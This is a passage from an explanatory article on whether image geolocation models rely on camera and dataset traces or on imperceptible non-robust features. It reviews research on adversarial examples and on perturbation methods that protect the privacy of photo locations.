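A stricter experiment would start with a single edit to a photograph, such as repainting the yellow centre line of a Norwegian road white, as it would be in Sweden. If the model's guess moves to Sweden, the tester records the model's internal numbers for both versions. The tester then runs the original photograph again, but at one chosen layer replaces the numbers that the edit changed with those from the edited version. If the guess again moves to Sweden, those numbers are enough to produce the effect of the edit. Running the edited photograph with the original numbers should then return the guess to Norway.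 As a control, the tester makes the same edit to a random patch of equal size. The edit does not have to be visible to a person, so the procedure would work equally well for a faint pattern suspected of revealing the location.

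## Checking for traces of the camera and the dataset

A model may name the right country because of the equipment that produced a picture rather than the place it shows. Cameras, lenses, compression and later editing all leave patterns in the pixels called acquisition traces. If most training pictures from one country share a trace, training rewards the model for using it to identify that country. The trace is a shortcut, because it stops working when someone photographs the same country with different equipment.

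### Google's cameras and cars as clues

GeoGuessr players use clues of this kind openly and call them "meta". Google has used several generations of Street View camera since 2007. The oldest produced blurry, pale pictures and the newest produce sharp, vivid ones, so image quality alone can rule out a country that Google photographed only with a different generation. Parts of the car are often visible too. Players recognise Kenya by the snorkel (a raised air intake) at the front of the car, and Ghana by a strip of black tape on the roof rack. In Nigeria, an escort vehicle often follows the camera car. The truck bed that helped one of Hays's experts choose a US territory is the same sort of clue.

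The season of filming can also reveal the country. If Google's cars drove through a country in a single dry summer, every Street View picture of it shows yellow verges and a high sun, even if the verges are green for most of the year. A resident's spring photograph would not match those pictures.

Equipment can be stronger evidence than most things in the scene. Suppose Google filmed 90 percent of country A and 10 percent of country B with an older camera. If everything else is equal, recognising that camera gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A, about the same as five or six independent cues that are each 1.5 times as likely in A as in B. Recognising the camera doesn't help a model find the right town within A, so it should raise country accuracy more than street-level accuracy. It could also mislead the model on a holiday photograph, because a phone whose colours resemble the older camera's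 would push the guess towards A.

PIGEON could have learned most of these clues from its training pictures. Its encoder could probably detect a difference in colour, which a practised player can also see, but probably not a strip of tape. Other traces are so faint that few people would notice them even with two pictures side by side.

### What an embedding reveals about the camera

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked in 47 vision encoders for faint traces of how an image was processed and which camera took it. Some of the encoders had learned from pictures with category labels, some from pictures alone, and some, including CLIP, from pictures with captions. For each encoder, the researchers trained a linear probe to identify the processing or the camera from the embedding.

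To test for traces of processing, the researchers altered ordinary photographs themselves, choosing the treatment at random so that a photograph's subject gave no clue to how it had been processed. The JPEG settings, for example, combined three quality levels (75, 85 and 95) with two ways of storing colour.

| Property | Options | Chance (%) | Accuracy of encoders trained with captions |
|---|---|---|---|
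| JPEG compression | 6 | 16.7 | Over 80% for the best |
| Sharpening | 3 | 33.3 | Over 80% for the best |
| Amount of resizing | 3 | 33.3 | Over 80% for the best |
| Method of resizing | 4 | 25.0 | Lower, but well above chance for the best |
| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11.1 | Over 20% for all, over 30% for some |

Encoders trained with captions generally revealed the most about processing, and those trained on pictures alone the least.

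The camera test was harder to set up, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera records and made sure that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training set and the test set. They also masked the central 95 percent of every picture, after which the encoders could no longer recognise what it showed. The manufacturer could still be identified from the remaining border two to three times as often as by chance. This signal is real but weak, since even a 30 percent success rate means that seven answers in ten are wrong.

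One of the 47 encoders was the version of CLIP that PIGEON starts from. When Ramos and colleagues used it to look up the ten most similar embeddings for a photograph, this time without masking, 70 percent came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. For the encoders they list that were trained without captions, the figure was between 53 and 58 percent. Some of this similarity may come from subject matter, because people photograph different things with phones than with other cameras.

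To rule out that explanation, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then used one picture from a pair as a query and searched for the other by comparing embeddings. Every encoder did worse when the wrong pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query. For at least one encoder, the share of correct first results fell from nearly 100 percent to below 85 percent. In those failures, the query's embedding was closer to that of a different subject taken with the same type of camera than to that of the matching picture.

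Traces affected accuracy most when they correlated with the answer. Ramos and colleagues classified pictures by their nearest neighbours and varied the JPEG settings. For some encoders, accuracy was much higher when the correct category shared the test picture's setting than when the wrong categories did. When the settings were random, accuracy was only slightly lower than when they were all identical. A collection in which particular equipment is associated with particular countries is much closer to the case where settings depend on the category than to the random one.

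These results apply only partly to Street View. The pictures in the processing tests are typically a few hundred pixels across, so the encoders hardly shrink them. The Street View scenes in *GeoRC* are 1,546 pixels high, and shrinking one to 336 pixels reduces the 8-pixel blocks of JPEG compression to less than 2 pixels each, which would remove most of the block pattern. Colour processing, dark corners and lens distortion extend over much larger areas, so a geolocation model could more plausibly use them as traces.

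### How training creates this sensitivity

In a follow-up paper, *Invisible Shortcuts*, the same group (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested where the sensitivity comes from. They gave each category in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, its own JPEG setting, then varied the share of pictures that received their category's setting instead of a random one. The larger that share, the better a probe could read the JPEG setting from the trained network. Once the share was high, the network also became worse at recognising ordinary test pictures. Its accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link between setting and category, because it had learned to use the compression as evidence of the category.

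The probes also became better at identifying resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although only the JPEG setting had been correlated with the category. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the network had become sensitive to faint traces in general. If so, a geolocation model that learns one such shortcut may also learn others.

Links between subject and camera also occur without anyone planting them. Among about 40 million web pictures with camera records, pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues measured the strength of such links with Cramér's V,

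$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}$$

where χ² measures how far the counts depart from independence, *n* is the number of pictures and *k* is the number of subjects or of camera settings, whichever is smaller. V is 0 if there is no link and 1 if one determines the other. They trained CLIP-style networks on three sets of 6.4 million pictures with values of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The set with the strongest link consistently produced the network whose recognition suffered most from camera differences.

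The same calculation would work for a geolocation collection, with countries in place of subjects. If Google had filmed every country with only one type of camera, V would be 1, even if many countries shared a type. Google has returned to many countries with newer cameras, so the real value must be lower, but it could easily exceed 0.396.

The information's location in the network offers another clue. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, probes predicted the JPEG setting most accurately from the middle layers and less accurately from the later ones. In the network with the strong artificial link, probe accuracy kept rising through the last layer. A geolocation model that still holds detailed camera information in its last layers would therefore be worth examining more closely.

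### A shortcut through the lens

Networks can also pick up a trace that their designers did not anticipate. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut two small patches from a photograph and trained a network to work out their relative position, such as whether one was above the other. They hoped the network would have to learn about objects, since it helps to know that a cat's ears are above its paws. They left gaps between the patches and shifted them at random so that lines running from one patch into the other could not reveal the answer.

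The network instead used colour fringes left by the camera lens. A lens bends colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras the green part of the picture is a little smaller than the red and blue parts. This leaves thin green and magenta fringes that change with distance from the centre. The network could tell from these fringes where on the lens each patch came from, so it could work out the patches' relative position without any knowledge of cats.

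Doersch and colleagues confirmed this by training a network to give a patch's absolute position in the picture. On the tenth of the pictures where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always answering with the centre. They then removed the green–magenta part of every pixel's colour. With *x* for the red, green and blue values, the new values are

$$x' = x - \frac{a\cdot x}{a\cdot a}\,a, \qquad a=(-1,\,2,\,-1)$$

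A slightly green pixel with values (100, 130, 110) becomes roughly (108, 113, 118). People could hardly see the change, but the error rose to 0.321, so more than half of the advantage over guessing the center was gone. The rest may have come from the content of the patches, since sky, for example, is usually near the top.

The effect was strong only in some pictures, and the task was to find a position in the frame, not on the Earth. Still, a geolocation model could use traces of the lens if they correlated with location. For example, if the camera cars in one region all carried the same lens, its colour fringes could help to identify the region. Nobody has reported finding this in a geolocation model, but the colour correction would be an easy way to test for it.

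### Recognising the collection instead of the place

A trace may also identify the collection a picture comes from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to sort pictures from three large web collections, including the Flickr collection YFCC100M, by source. The network sorted 84.7 percent of new pictures correctly. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 percent, and random guessing gives 33.3 percent. As a control, Liu and He split one collection into three parts at random. A network trained to tell the parts apart did no better than chance on new pictures.

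To test whether invisible traces explained the result, the researchers tried to destroy them in both the training and test pictures. Accuracy fell to 75.1 percent with heavy noise, 78.1 percent with heavy blur and 68.4 percent at a resolution of 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network must use more than low-level traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this because the collections differ in the original size of their pictures. Networks usually receive every picture at one standard size, but enlarging a small picture softens it and reducing a large one removes detail. The researchers showed 1,000 artificial textures, which depicted nothing, to networks trained on the same task. At 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in the DataComp collection, the networks assigned between 75 and 83 percent of the textures to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels,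 they assigned about half to CC, where that size is common.

When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every photograph to 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224, accuracy fell from 84–87 percent to 68–72 percent. They also trained networks only on what resizing removes, the difference between a picture and a copy that had been shrunk and enlarged again. Those networks reached 88–89 percent accuracy.

The textures are good evidence that original size affects the answer. The other two experiments are less clear, because shrinking a photograph also removes real detail, and the difference images still contain the outlines of objects. Even after the double resizing, the networks were right about twice as often as chance. The collections probably differ in both content and processing, and no experiment has measured how much each contributes. The dispute matters to geolocation testers because noise and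 blur may leave another trace intact.

In a geolocation model, recognising the collection helps only if different collections supply different places, as with Singapore and Brunei in the *GeoSEAN* data.

A medical study gives an extreme example of this sort of confounding. Dartmouth Health reports that its researchers trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The models scored 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer (Medical Independent, 2025). The score is the chance that a model rates a random abstainer as more likely to abstain than a random consumer, so guessing gives 0.5.

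X-ray equipment, markers and patients differ between clinics. If people who avoid beer are more common at one clinic, a model that recognises the clinic's machine can predict who avoids beer without using the knee. Part of the beer result could come from the knees themselves, since both knees and beer drinking vary with age, sex and weight. According to Healthcare in Europe, the models could also learn the year of an X-ray, and correcting for the known differences helped only marginally. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the predictions' attribution maps spurious.

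The shortcut would be more direct in geolocation, because identifying a camera used in only one country is enough to identify the country. The diet models had to link the machine to a clinic, and then the clinic to its patients' habits.

### Changing the trace and keeping the scene

The easiest check is to re-encode every test picture at the same size and JPEG quality and see whether the errors grow. If they do, the model may have relied on the original differences in size and compression, or re-encoding may have removed detail it needed. Human players who see the same re-encoded pictures can serve as a control. If the errors stay the same, the tester still has to confirm that the trace is gone, for instance by checking that a probe can no longer recover it from the embedding. Redrawing the scene with an image generator would not guarantee a picture free of such traces. Stojnić and colleagues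 trained networks on generated images with uniform compression, and these networks still became sensitive to JPEG settings and resizing.

Exchanging traces is more informative than removing them. Take scenes from countries A and B, and give each scene both the processing typical of A (*a*) and the processing typical of B (*b*). Write *L*(A, *b*) for the average log odds of A over B when a scene from A has B's processing, and so on. The effect of the trace is then

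$$T = \tfrac12\big[L(A,a)-L(A,b)+L(B,a)-L(B,b)\big]$$

and the effect of the scene is

$$S = \tfrac12\big[L(A,a)-L(B,a)+L(A,b)-L(B,b)\big]$$

If the four values are 3 and 2 for the scenes from A and −1 and −2 for those from B, *T* is 1 and *S* is 4, so changing the processing multiplies the odds by 2.7 and changing the scene multiplies them by 55. This model uses the trace but relies mainly on the place. Software can swap compression, sharpening and resizing, but swapping lenses and sensors requires photographing the same spot with two cameras, as Ramos and colleagues did for their 730 pairs.

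A tester with access to the weights could also insert a correction between the encoder and the part that chooses a location. Stojnić and colleagues trained a single linear layer to hide JPEG settings from a probe while keeping the embedding close to the original. The layer also reduced sensitivity to the camera, and general recognition stayed the same or improved slightly. If adding the same layer to a geolocation model barely changed its errors, these traces would probably matter little. A large rise in error would be harder to interpret, because the layer might also have removed useful cues such as the colour of the soil.

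A tester can also check for camera traces by training a model on pictures from some cameras and testing it on pictures from others in the same countries. As a control, the tester trains a second model on the same number of pictures, drawn from all the cameras. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they removed the test photographers' pictures from the reference data, and accuracy fell sharply. But a photographer's pictures share much more than a camera, and other people in the same country may own the same type of camera. A cleaner comparison would use photographers who replaced their camera but kept taking pictures in the same area.

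The last check is to test models on pictures from a different source. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) compares Street View images of Korea with private photographs that the researchers took. Some commercial models placed fewer of the private photographs within 1 km of the true location. Gemini had the largest drop, which the researchers think may reflect greater familiarity with Street View. But most models did better on the private photographs at 100 m and at 20 km, probably because the pictures were sharper and had clearer text. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) suggests that private photographs are also easier to locate because they show a wider view and more context. Changing the source therefore changes the difficulty of the scenes as well as the camera.

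A model can pass a test on data from another source and still depend on a shortcut that both sources share. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that testing on outside data alone may not reveal such shortcuts.

### What PIGEOTTO's results rule out

The best evidence against a large role for Street View traces comes from PIGEOTTO, PIGEON's single-photograph version. Haas and colleagues trained it on 4,166,186 Flickr photographs and 340,579 landmark pictures from Wikipedia, with no Street View images. They tested it on GWS15k, which consists entirely of Street View images, mostly from places that the Flickr training photographs did not cover. PIGEOTTO's median error was 415 km, compared with about 2,500 km for GeoDecoder, the best earlier system.

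The table compares the two systems on Flickr photographs (IM2GPS3k) and on Street View. It gives the percentage of guesses within each distance.

| Test pictures | System | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | GeoDecoder | 12.8 | 33.5 | 45.9 | 61.0 | 76.1 |
| Flickr | PIGEOTTO | 11.3 | 36.7 | 53.8 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
| Street View | GeoDecoder | 0.7 | 1.5 | 8.7 | 26.9 | 50.5 |
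| Street View | PIGEOTTO | 0.7 | 9.2 | 31.2 | 65.7 | 85.1 |

When the test images changed from Flickr photos to Street View, the share that GeoDecoder placed within 750 km fell by 34 percentage points, while PIGEOTTO's fell by 7. Within 2,500 km, PIGEOTTO did as well as before. It cannot have learned from its geolocation training which countries Google filmed with which camera, and a link between phones and countries on Flickr would not help with Google's cameras, so it must have found the right part of the world mostly from the scenes. Within 1 km it did no better than GeoDecoder, as expected in places that neither model was trained on.

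GWS15k had not been released, so Haas and colleagues rebuilt it from the published procedure, and the two systems were not tested on exactly the same pictures. CLIP's training pictures may also have included some Street View scenes with the country named in the caption, though probably too few to explain the result.

PIGEOTTO's success also does not rule out that PIGEON, which did train on Street View, uses traces of Google's cameras as a shortcut. An early version of PIGEON that received one view per location placed 82.8 percent of its Street View test locations within 750 km, 17 percentage points more than PIGEOTTO did on GWS15k. Camera traces could account for some of that gap, but so could PIGEON's training on images of ordinary roads or a difference in difficulty between the two test sets.

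Nobody appears to have measured how much of any model's geolocation accuracy depends on acquisition traces. Ramos and colleagues tested object recognition and image search, and Stojnić and colleagues write that the effect on other tasks and on benchmarks "remains open". The indirect evidence is mixed. Encoders trained with captions tend to hold more information about both cameras and places, as one would expect if camera traces helped with geolocation, but the place names in captions explain this at least as well. By contrast, *Pinpoint* (2026) lists HierLoc as finding the right country for 82.9 percent of street-level pictures, against 76.2 percent for the generative model by Dufour and colleagues, and HierLoc uses DINOv3, whose predecessor DINOv2 was among the encoders least sensitive to the camera. But nobody has published the same test for DINOv3, and the two systems differ in other ways.

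For ordinary photographs, a camera trace is probably a weak cue, because manufacturers sell the same phones in most of the world. Suppose Apple made 60 percent of the cameras in country A and 15 percent in country B. Knowing that a picture came from an iPhone would give odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A. If a model identified the manufacturer correctly only 30 percent of the time and spread its errors evenly over the eight other manufacturers, the answer "Apple" would give odds of 1.8 to 1.

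## Testing for image features that people cannot see

A geolocation model may get some of its accuracy from real patterns in photographs that are too faint for people to see. Training would reward a model for using them. The patterns could come from the camera or from the place itself, where the texture of leaves or road surfaces might have a slight regularity. If models do use them, no list of visible cues could fully explain a guess, and Alexander's impression that o3 works from cues people can understand would be incomplete at best.

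The best evidence that models use image features people cannot see comes from pictures of objects and animals. Geolocation studies have mostly tested the narrower question of whether a barely noticeable change to a photograph can change a model's guess.

### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the idea a precise form. Take two classes, say two countries, and write *y* = +1 for one and *y* = −1 for the other. A feature *f* is any function that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

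$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

so that it tends to be positive for one country and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the most damaging change δ from some permitted set:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

The permitted set usually contains changes that a person would hardly notice. A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition but does not meet the second for any γ ≥ 0.

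Suppose every photograph from country A contains a faint checkerboard, in which pixels are alternately one brightness step (out of 255) too light and one step too dark, and every photograph from country B contains the reverse pattern. Nobody would see the pattern, because the scene makes each pixel vary by about 50 steps. But a program can average the pattern over all 112,896 pixels of a 336-by-336 picture. If the variation is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging reduces it from 50 steps to 0.15, which makes a one-step pattern easy to detect. The usefulness of this feature is 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. However, someone allowed to change each pixel by two steps can turn one checkerboard into the other, and the feature's usefulness then becomes −0.99.

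Suppose the redness of the soil, by contrast, averages 20 steps above a midpoint in country A and 20 steps below it in country B, and varies by 20 steps within each country. Its usefulness is lower, at 0.71, but the same two-step change reduces it only to 0.64.

A statistically ideal classifier would still depend mostly on the checkerboard. For independent features with bell-curve variation, the ideal weight of feature *k* is proportional to

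$$w_k \propto \frac{\mu_k}{\sigma_k^2}$$

where μ is half the gap between the two countries' averages and σ is the spread within each. That gives a weight of about 45 for the checkerboard and 0.05 for redness, so one step of checkerboard counts about 900 times as much as one step of redness. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a more general version of this model. They traced a classifier's fragility to a mismatch between the changes that matter statistically and the changes that people regard as large.

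### Training on labels that look wrong

To show that real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to take them out. They trained a network adversarially, on pictures altered in whatever small way most increased its errors, so that non-robust features were of little use to it. They used pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes such as dogs and planes. For each one, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the network computed the same features from it as from the original. They then gave the adjusted picture the original's label. Any feature that the network ignored still came from the unrelated picture, so it no longer predicted the label.

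They then trained a fresh network on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they did the same with pictures adjusted to match the features of a standard network. The last two columns give accuracy after an attacker has changed each test picture by a total of 0.25 or 0.5, which is roughly 1 or 2 steps out of 255 if spread evenly across the picture.

| Training | Unaltered (%) | Change of 0.25 (%) | Change of 0.5 (%) |
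|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, pictures matched to the adversarially trained network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, pictures matched to the standard network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training pictures therefore made a network much less fragile, so at least part of the fragility must come from what the pictures contain rather than from how networks learn.

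The other experiment tested whether a network can recognise objects from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly until a standard network put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

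In one version, the researchers chose each new class at random. In the other, they changed every class to the next one in a fixed order, which made the visible evidence misleading. All the dogs then had the same wrong label, so a network that learned from their visible shape would give real dogs that label too and score close to zero. Restricted ImageNet, in the table, is a set of larger pictures in nine broad groups of animals.

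| Training labels | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered pictures | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random new labels, altered pictures | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Fixed shift of labels, altered pictures | 43.7 | 64.4 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 11.1 |

The small alterations must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary pictures and helps to recognise them. The 43.7 percent figure is the accuracy a network can achieve when the visible evidence is misleading. A normal network learns from both visible and faint features when they agree, so the figure isn't the share of its accuracy that comes from faint patterns.

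Alterations computed to fool one network often fool another, an effect researchers call transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with shifted labels. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the most easily fooled by alterations made for the original network, as one would expect if networks pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues also argue that as long as a model relies on such features, an explanation of its reasons cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

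### The objections and the replies

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), Gabriel Goh of OpenAI suggested that the alterations might contain weak versions of visible features. Pushing a dog towards "plane" could make the whole picture slightly bluer, and people also use blue sky as a cue. Goh trained a simple classifier on ten features that small changes provably cannot overturn. With random labels it reached 23.5 percent on CIFAR-10, so visible features could explain a good part of that result. With shifted labels it reached only 6.8 percent, worse than guessing. The authors replied that they had designed the shifted labels to deal with this problem, and Goh agreed that that version was stronger evidence.

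*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some alterations contain no useful features for a network to learn. Nakkiran computed changes that fooled one network but not ten others, then repeated the test with shifted labels. The table shows his results on CIFAR-10 when no colour value could change by more than 8 steps out of 255. The last two columns are for a new network trained on the altered pictures.

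| Alterations | Fool the target network (%) | Fool a different network (%) | New network gives the correct label (%) | New network gives the shifted label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

With Nakkiran's alterations, the new network learned only the misleading visible evidence. With the standard method, it followed the visible evidence more often than the faint evidence (40.4 against 23.7 percent). When he limited the total size of the change instead, it followed the faint evidence more often (33.2 against 27.3 percent). Networks can evidently learn from both, and which they follow more often depends on the kind of alteration.

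Nakkiran also built a test case with no faint cues in the images. He trained a network to tell almost entirely black squares from almost entirely white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. The network memorised the wrong labels, and changing the brightness by 1 percent could then reverse nearly all its answers. A simple rule could have stayed correct under changes 90 times as large.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They wrote that they had meant to claim only that some, not all, such fragility comes from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's alterations neither transfer nor teach a new network anything, which strengthens the link between transfer and real features.

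Eric Wallace's objection is the most relevant to geolocation. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), he trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1 percent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, and used it to label the training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures that it labeled wrongly, and he didn't alter them. A new network trained on these pictures and their wrong labels still got 49.7 percent of the test pictures right. Wallace concluded that wrong labels produced by a trained network leak information about that network, and that a new network can learn from them without the faint alterations.

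Engstrom and colleagues replied with their own hypothesis, that the network's features leak into its labels. They suggested that a half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because the picture is green, so a network trained on its labels learns to associate green with frogs. This is a fair reply, but people can easily see green grass, so Wallace's result shows only that a network can learn from labels that look wrong to people without using anything invisible. To show that a network uses faint patterns, an experiment has to make those patterns and the visible evidence point to different labels, as the shifted labels do.

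Another dispute is about the definitions, which Nakkiran considers empty because their formal wording gives every collection of pictures non-robust features. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes one way this can happen. A feature that adds a large multiple of a meaningless faint pattern to the redness of the soil is useful because of the soil and fragile because of the pattern, even though no faint pattern predicts anything. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but reply that a network that learned such a sum from the shifted labels would have failed on ordinary pictures, and theirs did not.

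Another comment described networks trained and tested on pictures filtered to keep only the finest detail. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people, but the networks still chose the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories half the time. The information they used was already in the original photographs and was not added by an attacker or a half-trained network.

Later work has complicated both halves of the claim. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw altered images and picked the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the images, they chose correctly well above chance, so people can at least partly perceive some of the patterns that cause networks to mislabel images. But choosing from a list is much easier than noticing a pattern unprompted. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*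 (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. A small change to an image could then activate one feature through its overlap with another, without containing any real evidence for the feature it activates.

### Faint changes that move a location guess

To protect privacy, researchers have tried to hide where photographs were taken by making barely noticeable changes to them. According to *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026), early methods targeted specialised geolocation models and tended to transfer poorly to VLMs. More recent methods target VLMs directly.

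In *GeoShield*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025) altered 1,602 Street View pictures from 88 countries, changing no colour value by more than 8 out of 255. They couldn't see inside the commercial models they tested, so they computed the changes on three versions of CLIP and relied on the changes also working on the commercial models. As a control, they added random noise. The table gives the percentage of guesses within 200 km of the true location.

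| Model | Unaltered | Random noise | GeoShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.6 | 40.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 9.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 47.6 | 47.1 | 32.4 |

The noise result shows that the pattern of the change matters, not just its size. Averaging removes noise as easily as it removes the variation of the scene, so the result isn't evidence that the models don't use faint patterns. If random noise of up to 8 steps covered the imaginary checkerboard, the uncertainty in reading it would still be only 0.15 steps.

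Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to make changes that look more natural. They set no limit for individual pixels. Instead, three expert assessors compared the protected pictures with the originals and gave them average scores above 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness and similarity. The researchers steered the changes with GeoCLIP and tested five commercial models, and they also ran GeoShield again. These are the median errors in kilometres on about a hundred Street View pictures:

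| Model | Unaltered | GeoShield | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 107 | 153 | 303 |
| GPT-4.1 | 127 | 391 | 404 |
| GPT-5 | 178 | 398 | 362 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 205 | 341 | 429 |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 423 | 604 | 721 |

Both methods made every model worse. The share of guesses within 1 km also fell. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, it fell from 11 to 3 percent with the new method, though that is a difference of eight pictures out of a hundred.

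GeoShield was far less effective in the rerun than in its designers' own test. Liu and colleagues found that it cut the share of GPT-4.1's guesses within 750 km of the true location from 78.0 to 20.9 percent. In the rerun, the share fell only from 77.8 to 59.6 percent. The model did about equally well on the unaltered pictures in both studies, so differences in how the researchers prepared or resized the altered pictures may explain the gap. Until someone resolves this, it is safer to say that faint changes can shift a commercial model's guess by a few hundred kilometres than that they can stop it from locating a photograph.

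Nor are these changes always invisible. Wang and colleagues report that methods which alter pixels directly, including GeoShield, leave noticeable marks, especially in backgrounds.

### Where the altered guesses land

The direction in which the guesses move is better evidence about faint patterns than the size of the error. Wang and colleagues' method raises the similarity that GeoCLIP finds between a picture and a chosen false location, such as Australia, rather than simply disrupting the picture. If GeoCLIP and GPT-5 had learned the same faint signs of Australia, strengthening those signs should pull GPT-5's guess towards Australia.

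This did not happen with the everyday photographs that Wang and colleagues took from DoxBench, a collection from California. They altered the photographs to make GeoCLIP place them in the capitals of Australia, China and India. GPT-5's average error rose from 20 km to between 113 and 206 km, but every location it gave was still within 750 km of the true one. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.5. The changes made it harder for these two models to find the right town but did not make California look like another country to them.

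That result doesn't rule out shared faint signs of place. The photographs still contained all their visible evidence, which may have outweighed a weak push towards Canberra, and the push couldn't be made stronger without making the pictures look unnatural. But a positive result would have been the best reason to believe in such signs, and the test didn't produce one.

GeoShield's design suggests another explanation for its success. The method uses a VLM to list things in the picture that could reveal the location, such as "European Architecture" or a television tower. It then makes faint changes to the pixels so that CLIP's embedding reflects those things less strongly. If this works on GPT-4o as it does on CLIP, GPT-4o may fail to recognise a building that anyone can see.

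GeoShield seems to affect more than location guesses. Liu and colleagues asked LLaVA, an open VLM, to describe pictures before and after altering them in several ways. On a standard measure of shared wording, the two descriptions scored 0.25 for GeoShield and 0.50 for a method that barely changed the location guesses. A model that describes a scene differently may well locate it differently too, for reasons unrelated to any special geographic pattern.

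### Visible edits do more

Editing the cues themselves has a larger effect. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi and colleagues replaced small cues with others that fitted a similar-looking place elsewhere. GPT-5-mini then placed 2.5 percent of photographs within 1 km, down from 17.0 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash placed 3.8 percent, down from 25.7 percent. The median error rose from tens of kilometres to more than 1,000.

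Jin and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same task. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40.2 percent of unprotected photographs within 500 m of where they were taken, and 14.6 percent after their program had painted over the revealing details. With the strongest earlier method for hiding locations, the figure was 1.72 times as high, or about 25 percent.

A visible edit is also easier to interpret. If adding a shop sign changes the model's guess to another country, people can read the sign and see why. When an edit is too faint to notice, the changed guess alone doesn't show whether the edit added false evidence, hid true evidence or triggered a fault in the network.

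### Sensitivity is not reliance

A model can be extremely sensitive to a faint pattern that plays no part in its ordinary guesses. Suppose a simple geolocator computes the log odds of country A over country B as

$$L = 2s + 40h$$

where *s* is a visible soil measure, equal to 1 in photographs from A and −1 in photographs from B, and *h* is the strength of some faint pattern. In real photographs *h* is never more than 0.005 from zero and has nothing to do with the country. It then adds or subtracts at most 0.2, which is never enough to change a guess. But an attacker who sets *h* to −0.1 in a photograph from A lowers *L* from 2 to −2. The odds go from 7 to 1 in favour of A to 7 to 1 against. Erasing the pattern from every ordinary photograph would cost this model nothing.

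A feature contributes to accuracy only if it differs between places in unaltered photographs and the model gives it weight. An attack requires only the second condition, so a successful attack doesn't show that the feature helps the model locate ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues therefore trained a new network on their altered pictures and tested it on ordinary ones, a step that neither GeoShield nor *Hiding in Plain Sight* includes. They also found a link between transfer and shared features, so an attack that transfers between models suggests that the models share features. But the features that CLIP shares with a commercial VLM certainly include buildings and trees, so transfer alone doesn't show that invisible features are involved.

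### Experiments that would answer the question

The most direct test would be to train two copies of one geolocator on the same photographs, one in the ordinary way and one adversarially. If the adversarially trained copy located unaltered photographs almost as well as the ordinary one, models would not need non-robust features to reach that accuracy, although the ordinary copy might still use them. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.4 percentage points. None of the geolocation studies described here includes this comparison.

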